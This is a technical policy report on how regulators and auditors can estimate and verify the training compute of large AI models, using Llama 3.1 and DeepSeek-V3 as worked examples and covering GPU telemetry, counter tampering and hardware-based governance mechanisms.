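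For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, the equivalent of 16,384 chips running for 78 days. At the BF16 peak, those hours would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reports an MFU of 38% to 43% depending on the stage, and 41% for the main configuration with all 16,384 chips. At 40%, the result is

3.084 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

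This is 16% above the simple formula and 8% above the detailed count by Erben and colleagues.

Downtime can explain most of the difference. In one 54-day period, Meta's training job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those interruptions were unplanned. Meta puts effective training time at more than 90% of elapsed time. Its MFU describes the chips while training is running, but the GPU-hours probably include time spent waiting for a restart. Subtracting 10% for downtime lowers the estimate to just under 4.0 × 10^25.

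Attention is the other likely cause. Meta's MFU falls only from 41% to 38% when the sequences are 16 times longer. If Meta had counted just 6N operations per token, MFU would have fallen much further, because much of the chips' time would have gone to attention operations left out of the count. So Meta's MFU almost certainly includes attention, and the hardware-based estimate should be closer to the detailed count than to 6ND.

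It is also unclear what the GPU-hours cover. Meta defines them as the total GPU time required for training each model. Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's description, adds that fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation also ran on Meta's production infrastructure, so the 30.84 million hours may include some of that work. The token count is also uncertain. In one passage, Meta's team describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with shorter sequences, then a further stage with longer ones. If the 800 billion tokens in that later stage were additional to the 15.6 trillion, the simple formula gives 4.0 × 10^25.

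The published records therefore contain more explanations than are needed to account for the gap, and an outsider can't tell which apply. This doesn't matter for the EU threshold of 10^25, because every version of the figure is about four times that.

For the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, Meta reports 7.0 million H100-hours. At the same 40% utilisation, this gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, right at the threshold, while the simple formula with 15 trillion tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24. The two agree only if utilisation was about 25%. Either the chips worked less efficiently on the smaller model or the hours include something besides its final training run. An auditor who uses the utilisation of a similar model could therefore easily put a developer on the wrong side of the threshold. A benchmark of the same model does not help much either. Nvidia reached 54% to 58% utilisation with the 405B model in BF16, and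 at 55% Meta's GPU-hours for that model would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The documents behind the inputs

An audit of either estimate comes down to checking a handful of documents.

| Input | Where it comes from | Who could alter it | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Model configuration file | Developer | Add up the matrices; compare with the values stored in the finished model |
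| Training tokens | Token log | Developer | Multiply steps by tokens per step; compare with step counts in saved copies of the model |
| Text length in each stage | Training configuration | Developer | Check whether the steps slowed down when the sequences got longer |
| Chips and hours | Scheduler log | Whoever runs the cluster | Compare with invoices, repair records and interruptions in the training log |
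| Peak speed | Chip datasheet | Chipmaker, though the developer picks the row | Inspect the chips; look up the number format in the training configuration |
| Utilisation | Step times in the training log | Developer | Recalculate from tokens per second; compare with similar runs |

The configuration file is the easiest record to test, because the finished model won't load with a false one. Small errors can still get through when people copy the values into a separate calculation. Meta's team reports that the model has 8 "key/value heads", which determine the size of two of the attention matrices. Nvidia's operation count uses 16, which makes its total about 1% too high.

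The token log needs more care because D has to count a token every time the model trains on it. The size of the dataset isn't enough if the developer repeated some of the text. Meta, for example, repeated some high-quality sources several times in its post-training data. Multiplying the number of training steps by the number of tokens in each step is a better check.

Meta's paper contains enough detail to try this. After the very start of training, each batch held about 8.4 million tokens until the model had trained on 2.87 trillion, and 16.8 million after that. At those sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.1 million steps. But Meta planned its learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter updates as training goes on, for 1.2 million steps. Completing the schedule would have taken 17.3 trillion tokens and brought the total to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Stopping a schedule early isn't suspicious,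 but an auditor would want to see the step count in the last saved copy of the model.

The best record to check against outside sources is the scheduler log, which shows which chips worked on which job and when. If the developer rents its chips, an auditor could compare this log with the cloud company's own log and invoices. Meta used its own scheduler, MAST, on its own clusters, so an auditor there could only compare Meta's records with each other.

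Such comparisons still have some value because a real training run leaves many incidental traces. Each of the 466 interruptions should appear in the scheduler log and as a gap in the training log, and many should also appear in the repair records. Meta also noticed that midday heat affected the chips and slowed training by 1% to 2%. Someone who invented or shortened a log afterwards would have to make all of these details consistent.

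Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting average chip participation, average utilisation and total running time instead of logs for every chip, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. This seems risky because the averages are enough to calculate training compute but lack the detail an auditor needs to test the estimate. A developer could instead submit the averages and keep the full logs available for the auditor to sample.

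### Which method suits a regulator

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods and mainly recommend the hardware-based one for regulation. They consider it simpler to implement, and it works for any training technique. When a developer trains a model through a search like AlphaGo Zero's, the chips' running time already includes the search, whereas the architecture-based method needs a new formula for it. The hardware-based method also protects trade secrets, because developers are less sensitive about how many chips they used than about a model's design or the size of its dataset. Cloud companies could confirm a rough hardware-based estimate without learning either.

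The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, calls the architecture-based formula more precise and often preferable, and sees the hardware-based method as useful for an initial assessment of which models might be over a threshold. The two positions differ because they are meant for different users. The Forum is advising developers, who already know N and D and can get the added precision without extra work. A regulator has to get both numbers from the developer and then find a way to check them.

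However, the advantages that Erben and colleagues claim apply mostly to the chip-hours. To test the declared utilisation, an auditor needs the tokens per second and the operations per token, which involve the same design details that the method was meant to keep private. Without these figures, the auditor can confirm only a ceiling or a wide range, so a developer close to the threshold will probably have to show its architecture and token logs to an auditor bound by a duty of confidentiality.

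Only the architecture-based method can separate different kinds of work on the same chips. In reinforcement learning, a model might generate ten answers to a question and then train on one of them. If each answer is T tokens long, generating all ten takes 20NT operations (2N × 10T) and training on the chosen one takes 6NT. GPU-hours give only the total for both. Chips also tend to run much further below their peak when generating text than when training, so using a single utilisation rate for the whole stage would overstate the compute.

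Erben and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A developer could run counted and uncounted work on separate machines, but moving data between them might slow training. They therefore recommend that the counting rule not exclude particular techniques. The Commission's rule does exclude some, so a developer in the EU that uses the hardware-based method has to subtract the compute those techniques used, and will often need the architecture-based formula to calculate it.

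Before training starts, the architecture-based estimate needs only the planned model size and amount of text. The hardware-based estimate also needs a forecast of utilisation, but a developer that has run smaller trials on the same cluster can make a good guess.

Neither method works well when part of the computation happens on someone else's machines. A developer that buys synthetic data from a competitor's closed model knows how many tokens it received and what it paid, but not which chips produced the data or how many parameters the model has. Casper and colleagues propose letting the developer estimate the compute from context and the market price of computing, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset.

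## How closely separate estimates agree

An auditor who has both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate can compare them. If the two really do come from separate evidence, agreement makes it less likely that either is badly wrong. How much less likely depends on how far honest estimates usually differ.

### How far honest estimates differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. Across 23 comparisons, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also report a strong correlation (R² of 0.897), but this is weak evidence that the two estimates for any single model are close. If some models took thousands of times more compute than others, the estimates will correlate strongly even when many pairs differ by a factor of two.

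Some of the gaps must have been much larger than the average. Erben and colleagues describe the ratio as the higher estimate divided by the lower one, so it can't be less than 1. If no ratio were above 2, a set averaging 1.4 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, which would happen if every ratio were exactly 1 or exactly 2. The reported 0.68 therefore implies that at least one pair differed by more than a factor of two. (This doesn't follow if they actually averaged hardware-based estimates divided by architecture-based ones, since some of those ratios could be below 1.)

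Yet the same study states elsewhere that the two methods differ by a factor of two at most. It cites Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), in which Jaime Sevilla and five colleagues calculated both estimates for "a few models" and found that they differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. In a footnote, they wrote that the estimates "tend to be within a factor of 2 of each other". This describes a few models from 2022 or earlier and doesn't establish a maximum.

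Both comparisons cover only developers that published enough for an outsider to calculate both figures. Few of them had a legal threshold to stay under at the time, so they had little reason to understate their compute. The results therefore show how much estimates ordinarily differ when nobody is trying to deceive, but not how large a gap a dishonest developer would leave.

Erben and colleagues also report that taking the geometric mean of the two estimates reduces the difference to a factor of about 1.18, or roughly 20%. But the geometric mean of any two numbers that differ by a factor of 1.4 is about 1.18 times the lower one, so this doesn't show that the mean is within 20% of the true amount. If both estimates omit the same tokens, their mean omits them too. Erben and colleagues nevertheless round the 1.18 up to justify their 20% allowance for techniques that developers needn't track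 in detail.

### A tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare them. If the estimates differ by an implausible amount (more than tenfold) or don't fit other information from the developer, the regulator would treat this as evidence of non-compliance and could ask for the inputs and a more detailed justification. It could also calculate a third estimate itself, for example from the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the AI Act already allows the regulator to request the documents.

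A tenfold limit would catch some serious mistakes. For example, counting all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 instead of the 37 billion active ones makes the architecture-based estimate 18 times too high.

Deliberate understatement is much harder to catch this way. Suppose a developer uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP but declares 8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, by reporting half its actual token count. An auditor with an accurate hardware-based estimate would find only a twofold gap, which Erben and colleagues regard as ordinary. They acknowledge that disagreement of this size makes it harder to attribute a gap to fraud.

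The test is weaker still when combined with the study's proposal to average the two estimates. Suppose the hardware-based estimate is a correct 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer falsifies only the token count, which lowers the architecture-based estimate to 3.2 × 10^24. The estimates differ 9.7-fold, so they pass the test, and their geometric mean is 9.96 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. If the regulator uses the harmonic mean from the study's annex, a developer could use as much as 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and still pass the test with an average under the threshold in the same way. A sensible regulator would question a gap this large, and Erben and colleagues recommend a closer look whenever the estimates diverge significantly, but they don't specify how large a divergence counts as significant.

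Lowering the limit to twofold would help, but it would probably also lead auditors to accuse some honest developers. Auditors might do better to require an explanation for any gap above a factor of, say, 1.5, and to hold the gap against the developer only if the explanation fails. Legitimate causes such as downtime, long training texts or a different number format show up in the records, so an auditor can check whether they account for the difference.

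### When both estimates contain the same claim

These comparisons assume that the hardware-based estimate doesn't depend on the developer's token count, but it does if it uses the developer's own MFU, which is calculated from that count. If a developer halves its token count in every record, the two estimates will still agree perfectly, and neither the tenfold test nor any stricter limit can detect the understatement.

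This is a practical problem for dual reporting, because Erben and colleagues list MFU among the records developers should provide for the hardware-based estimate. They suggest that comparing developers could make the method more reliable, though still not conclusive. For instance, if a company's MFU were half that of competitors with similar models and chips, an auditor would have reason to ask why.

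The circularity may also have made the estimates in the 23 comparisons agree too closely. Some of the hardware-based estimates may have used an MFU that the developer calculated from its own token count, which would have guaranteed a close match. If so, independent estimates would differ by more than a factor of 1.4 on average. Published utilisation rates are also scarce. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

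### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough detail to try the comparison on a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reports that this pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have had to average 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists the H800's 16-bit peak as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The implied utilisation is therefore 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

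The 8-bit peak is more appropriate because DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, though it kept a few parts, including attention and the output layer, in more precise formats. A utilisation of 17% is slightly below the typical range of 20% to 60%, but DeepSeek gives a plausible reason in its report. In a mixture-of-experts model of this size, the chips must exchange so much data that communication would take about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote software to do both at once and assigned 20 of each chip's processing units to communication. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training in general, so neither figure looks unusual.

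The choice of format also affects whether an auditor could show from the chip-hours alone that DeepSeek stayed below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the 16-bit peak, 2.664 million hours would allow at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. At the 8-bit peak, the limit is 1.9 × 10^25, so the auditor would also have to establish that utilisation stayed below about 53%. It almost certainly did, but confirming this requires separate evidence of how efficiently the chips ran.

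The reported GPU-hours may also not be independent of the token count. DeepSeek's report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million, so DeepSeek may well have calculated the total from the rate instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the token count cancels out of the utilisation calculation, and an outsider would get the same 35% whether DeepSeek had trained on 7 trillion tokens or 30 trillion. The result would show that the claimed speed is plausible for this model on these chips, but not how long training continued. An auditor would need the scheduler log to determine that.

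The formula probably gives slightly too low a count as well. DeepSeek trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, using extra layers that a user can discard after training. If the 37 billion active parameters exclude these layers, the formula misses the arithmetic done in them. An auditor working only from the released model could easily overlook parts that were used only in training. The formula also leaves out part of the attention computation, as it did for Llama 3.1.

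The agreement between the two estimates doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek used for experiments. Its published hours exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one feature to see what effect it has. According to the same report, DeepSeek tested FP8 on two smaller models before using it for the full model, training them for about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with training in BF16. Neither estimate includes these tests, because both start from the records of the final run. The two estimates would agree just as well if DeepSeek had run ten times as many experiments, whether on the same cluster before the run began or on other machines.

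Some counting rules allow an estimate to leave out compute used outside the final training run. The omission matters if someone reads the figure as the cost of developing the model or uses it to judge how much compute the company has. According to the title of Epoch AI's article on research spending, final training runs account for less than half of developers' spending on R&D compute.

### Choosing the utilisation without the developer

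An auditor can avoid the circularity by taking the utilisation rate from another source. Epoch AI suggested a default of 30% for large language models in 2022, before developers had trained any of the models below, so the rate can't have been derived from those models' token counts. The table applies it to the chip-hours that Meta and DeepSeek published.

| Model | Architecture-based estimate (FLOP) | Peak speed used | Chip-hours at 30% utilisation (FLOP) | Hardware-based ÷ architecture-based |
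|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16-bit | 3.3 × 10^25 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 16-bit | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16-bit | 2.8 × 10^24 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8-bit | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.73 |

For the two Llama models, the estimates are within 20% of each other, which is close for a rule of thumb. The DeepSeek-V3 estimates agree equally well if the hardware-based one uses the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek trained the model mostly in FP8. With the FP8 peak, the hardware-based estimate is 73% higher than the other.

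If Meta had reported only half of the tokens it used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the architecture-based estimate would have been 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The ratio of the hardware-based estimate to the architecture-based one would have been 1.74, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3 at the 8-bit peak. An auditor who saw only these ratios couldn't tell which developer had misreported its token count.

Three models are too few to show how well a fixed rate works in general. The rates Epoch AI collected in 2022 ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to a reported 62% for a Google system, so 30% could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a particular developer. An auditor could estimate the rate better by running the declared model on the developer's cluster for an hour and counting the tokens. The number of training hours would still come from the developer, or from its cloud company's records if it rents its chips.

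### Estimates made from outside

Many developers publish neither token counts nor chip-hours for their models. Epoch AI still estimates the training compute of these models, and explains its methods in *Estimation*, a guide to its database. It counts operations when it can, because hardware-based estimates usually require an assumption about utilisation. If the model's design or the amount of training data is secret, it looks for clues about the hardware.

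Some estimates rely on very little information. Epoch AI based its estimate for Image GPT, an early OpenAI image model, on a remark in a blog post that training took "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 was then a common Nvidia chip. Epoch had to guess two of the four factors in its calculation. OpenAI hadn't stated the number format, so Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, given the model's size and the company behind it. It also assumed a utilisation of 30%. The result was 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

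If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using other models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable. Where possible, Epoch compares models of similar efficiency, since a model with better training methods reaches the same score with less compute. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

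Unlike the two standard methods, this one doesn't need any of the developer's records. Anyone with access to the model can run the tests, and a developer can't change the result by editing a log. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and use the same relationship between performance and compute to spot-check models declared far below the threshold.

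A model may score unusually well for its declared compute because it was trained on better data, learned from a stronger model or was trained for reasoning. A curve fitted to older models would greatly overestimate the training compute of a reasoning model such as o1. Erben and colleagues write that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. An unusually high score is therefore a reason to examine the records, but by itself it is poor evidence that the developer understated its compute.

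Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | Stated uncertainty | If the estimate is 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | The developer published the figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10-fold either way | 10^24 to 10^26 | Important details are ambiguous |
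| Speculative | 31-fold either way | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Credible ranges for the hardware and training time |

Even the narrowest interval is much too wide to decide whether a model near the EU threshold is over it. But the labels are coarse. A model with fully published inputs gets the same "Confident" label as one for which Epoch AI had to assume a utilisation of 30% to 50%, and the true error for the first is probably much smaller than threefold. Missing details can quickly increase the uncertainty. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on a single V100 but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

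Epoch AI gives its estimate for GPT-4 as an example of a speculative one. The estimate relies on second-hand reports that give a rough idea of how long OpenAI trained the model and on which hardware. Its uncertainty is a factor of 31 in either direction, so the top of the range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI also calls its compute estimate for o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, speculative. If it uses the word in the same sense as in the database, that estimate is just as uncertain.

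The best test of an outside estimate would be to compare it with inputs the developer later publishes. Without those inputs, Epoch AI can only test its benchmark method by withholding some of the scores it already has and checking whether the estimates remain reasonable. This can reveal an unstable curve, but not whether a secretive developer trains its models differently from the ones used to fit the curve.

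An outside estimate may also cover different computation from the declared figure. Epoch AI counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission includes unless the data is public. For Microsoft's phi-4, the figure under the Commission's rule could therefore be up to 25% higher than Epoch's even if both are correct.

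## Readings from counters inside the machines

To turn chip-hours into FLOP, an auditor needs a utilisation rate that doesn't depend on the developer's token count. Counters in the training software and the chips can supply one while a job is running. Only a few count operations, but most record how much of the time some part of a chip was busy or how much data passed through a connection, and the auditor has to convert those readings into FLOP.

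### Counting operations in software

*FlopCounterMode* is a counter built into PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to write training programs. It intercepts each operation as the program runs and uses a formula to calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the sizes of the matrices involved. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MKN arithmetic operations. One pass of an 8,192-token text through one of the larger attention matrices in Llama 3.1 405B therefore adds 2 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 16,384, or 4.4 × 10^12, to the count.

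PyTorch's count is an architecture-based estimate that the computer works out step by step without using the chip's own counters, so it would be the same on any hardware. If PyTorch has no formula for an operation and can't break it into operations it supports, it counts that operation as zero. Developers of large models often write their own fast routines for steps such as attention, so even an honest count could miss a good deal of the compute. An auditor should ask which operations ran without a formula.

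Training frameworks, the ready-made programs on which developers build large runs, often include their own counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia staff, describes two cases in which the counter in Megatron-LM was badly wrong. One job on 288 chips trained a mixture-of-experts model that shrank its data from a width of 2,048 to 512 before passing it to the experts. The counter assumed the full width, so its total was about three times the correct figure. The job appeared to run at 54% utilisation, but the corrected formula gave 18%. With an error of that size, a developer would declare 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 10^25. The other faulty formula treated every layer of a hybrid model as an ordinary layer. Both errors overstated the compute, but an outdated formula could just as easily omit some operations and understate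 it.

A profiler, such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute, comes closer to measuring training compute because it counts the instructions a chip executes. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, shows how to convert Nsight Compute's counts into operations. An addition or multiplication counts as one operation, and an instruction that does both counts as two. An instruction to the chip's tensor units, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, counts as 2,048. In a small experiment, *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of training on supercomputers, found that a standard formula for language models matched Nsight Compute's count.

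Developers don't leave a profiler running for months, because it slows the program down and someone has to set it up for each job. An auditor could profile a few training steps and multiply the result by the total number of steps, but the step count comes from the developer's records.

### What the chips report

Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) can run continuously because it adds very little load. Nvidia's *Profiling* documentation defines nearly all of DCGM's activity readings as shares of time or of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The table compares the main readings with the operation counters.

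| Reading | What it records | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| FlopCounterMode | Operations implied by the sizes of the tables | Operations, calculated |
| Nsight Compute | Instructions executed, converted to operations | Operations, counted |
| DCGM multiprocessor activity | Share of time in which the chip's multiprocessors had work assigned | Time |
| DCGM tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor units were busy | Time |
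| DCGM memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | Time |
| DCGM NVLink and PCIe readings | Bytes per second over the chip's connections | Traffic |

A reading can be high even when a chip is doing little arithmetic. Nvidia divides its chips into blocks called multiprocessors, and a multiprocessor counts as active even while its work is waiting for data from memory. Tensor activity is the most useful reading for an auditor, because nearly all training arithmetic goes through the tensor units. A tensor activity reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip was busy all the time or that the whole chip was busy a fifth of the time, but the amount of arithmetic is the same.

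### From tensor activity to FLOP

The conversion for one chip is

FLOP = tensor activity × clock speed × operations per cycle × time

and the auditor adds up the results for all chips. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each of which can do 4,096 operations per cycle in a 16-bit format. If the chip runs at 1,500 MHz with a tensor activity of 50%, that comes to

0.50 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 132 × 4,096 = 4.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s

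or about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Pedersen and colleagues use the same conversion but express the result as a share of peak speed.

Leaving out the clock speed can cause a large error. In an example from Nvidia's documentation, a test program on an A100 ran at about 253 trillion FLOP/s while tensor activity was 93%. Multiplying 93% by the A100's peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, which is 15% too high. The chip was probably running below its maximum clock speed, as chips under heavy load often do to limit power and heat.

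The conversion also assumes that every busy cycle does useful work. Tensor units process matrices in tiles of fixed size, and if a matrix doesn't fill the last tile, the software pads it with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2% to 3% on average for large matrices with well-chosen dimensions, and about 9% at most. The amount depends on the chip and the number format. *Pagoda* assumes that a model needs the same number of operations on any hardware. That holds for the count given by the formula, but the number of operations that chips execute varies with the amount of padding.

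Arithmetic outside the tensor units is a much smaller problem, since matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical language-model layer. The number format matters more because tensor activity measures only busy cycles. The same reading on an H100 represents twice as many operations in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

Pedersen and colleagues tested the conversion on 500 random matrix multiplications for each combination of chip and format. On H100s, the calculated utilisation was off by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the format. Correcting for padding reduced the error to 0.5 points or less, but the correction requires the exact matrix sizes and another run of the profiler.

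Across 608 training jobs on H100s, the chip readings and the developers' own MFU figures both averaged 25%, but they differed by 6.2 points for the average job, which is a quarter of the value. The two agreed much more closely on large jobs. In the five groups with 768 chips or more, the average gap was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or 2% to 12% of the MFU. These gaps are well within the European Commission's 30% margin, and a run near the EU threshold would normally use at least 768 chips.

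The paper attributes the largest disagreements to mistakes in the frameworks' formulas. But even without the 82 jobs affected by the two known mistakes, one job in six still differed by more than 10 points. Either more of the formulas are wrong or the chip readings have sizeable errors. For the 288-chip job, the chip reading was still 39% above the MFU after Megatron-LM's formula was corrected. Some difference is normal because tensor activity includes padding and any repeated forward passes, which the Commission's rule leaves out.

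An auditor could use counter readings to detect a false token count, which comparing written records can't reveal. Tensor activity doesn't depend on the count the developer reports, so the two would disagree unless the developer had also altered the readings. The readings also cover jobs for which nobody calculates MFU. When Nvidia reviewed some of its own clusters, it found MFU figures for only about a fifth of the workloads.

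### Shared chips, mixed formats and averages

The readings are hardest to interpret when a chip runs several jobs at once. Erben and colleagues, citing a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, write that utilisation can be measured for only one process per chip. If a chip trains one model while serving customers with another, a tensor activity reading of 60% covers both, and the auditor can't tell how much of it comes from training.

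Some Nvidia chips are a partial exception, because an operator can divide them into as many as seven partitions and DCGM can report on each one separately. But in a forum post, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user described a partition whose multiprocessors appeared to be active 129% of the time, which is impossible. One post doesn't show how common this is, but it is a good reason to test the partitions with a known workload before relying on their readings.

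Mixed number formats cause trouble even when a chip runs a single job. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, that used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats together. The 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak, so tensor activity alone would leave a fourfold uncertainty. They calculated an effective peak from the work done in each format:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak speed in that format)

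On an H100 that does half its operations in BF16 and half in FP8, the effective peak is about 1,320 trillion FLOP/s. Using this peak, the chip readings and the developer's MFU agreed to within 1 percentage point on average. But the calculation requires the number of operations in each format, which has to come from the software. The lab sometimes switched the run to BF16 alone for debugging. Utilisation then rose because the peak was lower, although the chips did about as many operations per second as before. An auditor who used a single peak throughout would have wrongly concluded that compute had increased.

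Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead of a log for each chip in clusters of 100,000 chips, but storing the full logs wouldn't be a problem. One reading per chip every 30 seconds for 100 days makes 29 billion readings, or about 230 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, which would fit on an ordinary disk. Hardware failures are more troublesome because someone has to match replaced chips and restarted jobs to the right run, and at one failure every 30 minutes there would be roughly 4,800 in that time.

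Multiplying average activity by average clock speed can also give the wrong number of busy cycles. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides about a cluster of H100s at RWTH Aachen University, includes an example in which the clock drops to 345 MHz when a chip is inactive. Suppose a chip works half the day at 1,900 MHz with a tensor activity of 60% and idles at 345 MHz for the other half. Its daily averages, 30% and about 1,120 MHz, multiply to about 337 million busy cycles per second, but the true average is 570 million. A developer that submits averages should therefore multiply each activity reading by the clock speed at that moment and average the products.

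Wassermann and colleagues ran into a related problem with a newer Nvidia interface. Fewer cycles pass while a chip idles at a low clock speed, so readings based on the share of cycles give too little weight to idle time. On a chemistry program and standard benchmarks, two of the activity readings differed from Nsight Compute's by 28 and 9 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed reduced the differences to 2.3 and 1.0 points. The interface doesn't release the raw counts behind its percentages, so users can't check the full calculation. It has separate tensor readings for integers and some floating-point formats, but not for 8-bit floating point. A separate reading for that format would have helped with DeepSeek-V3.

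### Who controls the readings

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states as background, without testing it, that a privileged host, meaning a server whose operator has full control, can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a chip. Nvidia's documentation supports at least the claim about suppression. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, and an administrator can pause collection for a whole server, after which the readings come back blank. A developer might also be able to understate its compute without touching the chips, by editing the database that stores the readings.

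An auditor can make tampering harder by running a known load on randomly chosen chips and checking that it shows up in the developer's logs. Nvidia supplies a program that generates such a load. This would test whether the logs record the chips' activity correctly on the day of the visit, but the developer could still alter the records of earlier months.

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid the counters altogether. In their scheme, an outsider sends a chip a puzzle and times the answer. A chip that is busy with other work answers late. They built four kinds of puzzle, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

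| Puzzle | What the chip has to do | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try many inputs until one meets a target | T4 | Slower when a language model ran on the same chip, and slower still with a larger model |
| Sequential delay | Square large numbers repeatedly, each step needing the last | T4 | Much steadier times than the hash search; slower alongside language models |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices 32,768 numbers wide on the tensor units | H100 | Slower alongside language models, most of all large ones |
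| Memory residency | Process 60 GB of random data that should already be in the chip's memory | H100 | More than 350 milliseconds slower if the data was elsewhere |

The T4 is an older, much smaller Nvidia chip. The memory test gave the clearest result. Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was too big for the H100's memory, so part of the random data spilled into the server's memory and the answers came noticeably late. The test used hardly any extra power because the puzzles arrived at random moments up to two minutes apart, but it ties up most of the chip's memory. The other three puzzles run continuously, which uses more power and slows legitimate work.

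The four puzzles can show whether a chip is free or something is competing for it, but they don't count operations. They could help an auditor check machines that a company declares idle. However, the experiments used individual chips instead of a cluster, and the competing programs were language models producing text, not training runs. Without thresholds or reported rates of false alarms and missed detections, a late answer is hard to use as evidence against anyone.

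To stop a company from sending the puzzles to other machines, they add a check that uses the small rounding errors typical of each type of chip. The check can distinguish an H100 from a T4 but not one H100 from another. They accept that a company with thousands of H100s could therefore cheat by keeping a few free to answer for the rest, unless the auditor challenged all the H100s at once.

### Signed readings from the chip

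Other researchers propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions that a chipmaker builds into a chip so that outsiders can check or limit its use. The most relevant one for audits would be a counter that attaches a digital signature to each reading. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the key never left the chip, a developer could delete a reading but couldn't change it without making the signature invalid. Each signed reading would have to identify the chip and the period, and give the number of busy cycles in each number format. It would also need a serial number so that auditors could tell if a reading was missing.

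*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds three designs for counting compute on a chip. The cheapest adapts the performance counters that H100s already have and adds logic to enforce a maximum. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

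A design by Petrie spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Every block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip stops working properly when the allowance runs out. The signature is on the licence that tops up the allowance, not on a reading from the chip. An auditor would therefore learn how much computation a licence permitted, which is an upper limit on what the developer did.

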